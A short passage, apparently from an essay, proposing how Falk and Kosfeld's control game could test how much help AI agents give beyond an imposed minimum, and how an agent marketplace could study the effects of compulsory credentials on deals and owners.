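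Falk and Kosfeld's game could be adapted to test agents. Researchers could ask an agent to help a partner when there is no minimum, when the partner demands one, and when a rule imposes the same minimum on everyone. They would measure how much help the agent gives beyond the minimum, since escrow and automatic checks can't secure that extra help. Hill and Shaw's comparison is a better model for studying owners. A marketplace that introduces compulsory credentials could record how many honest and dishonest deals it loses, and whether owners who already had credentials keep sending their agents.
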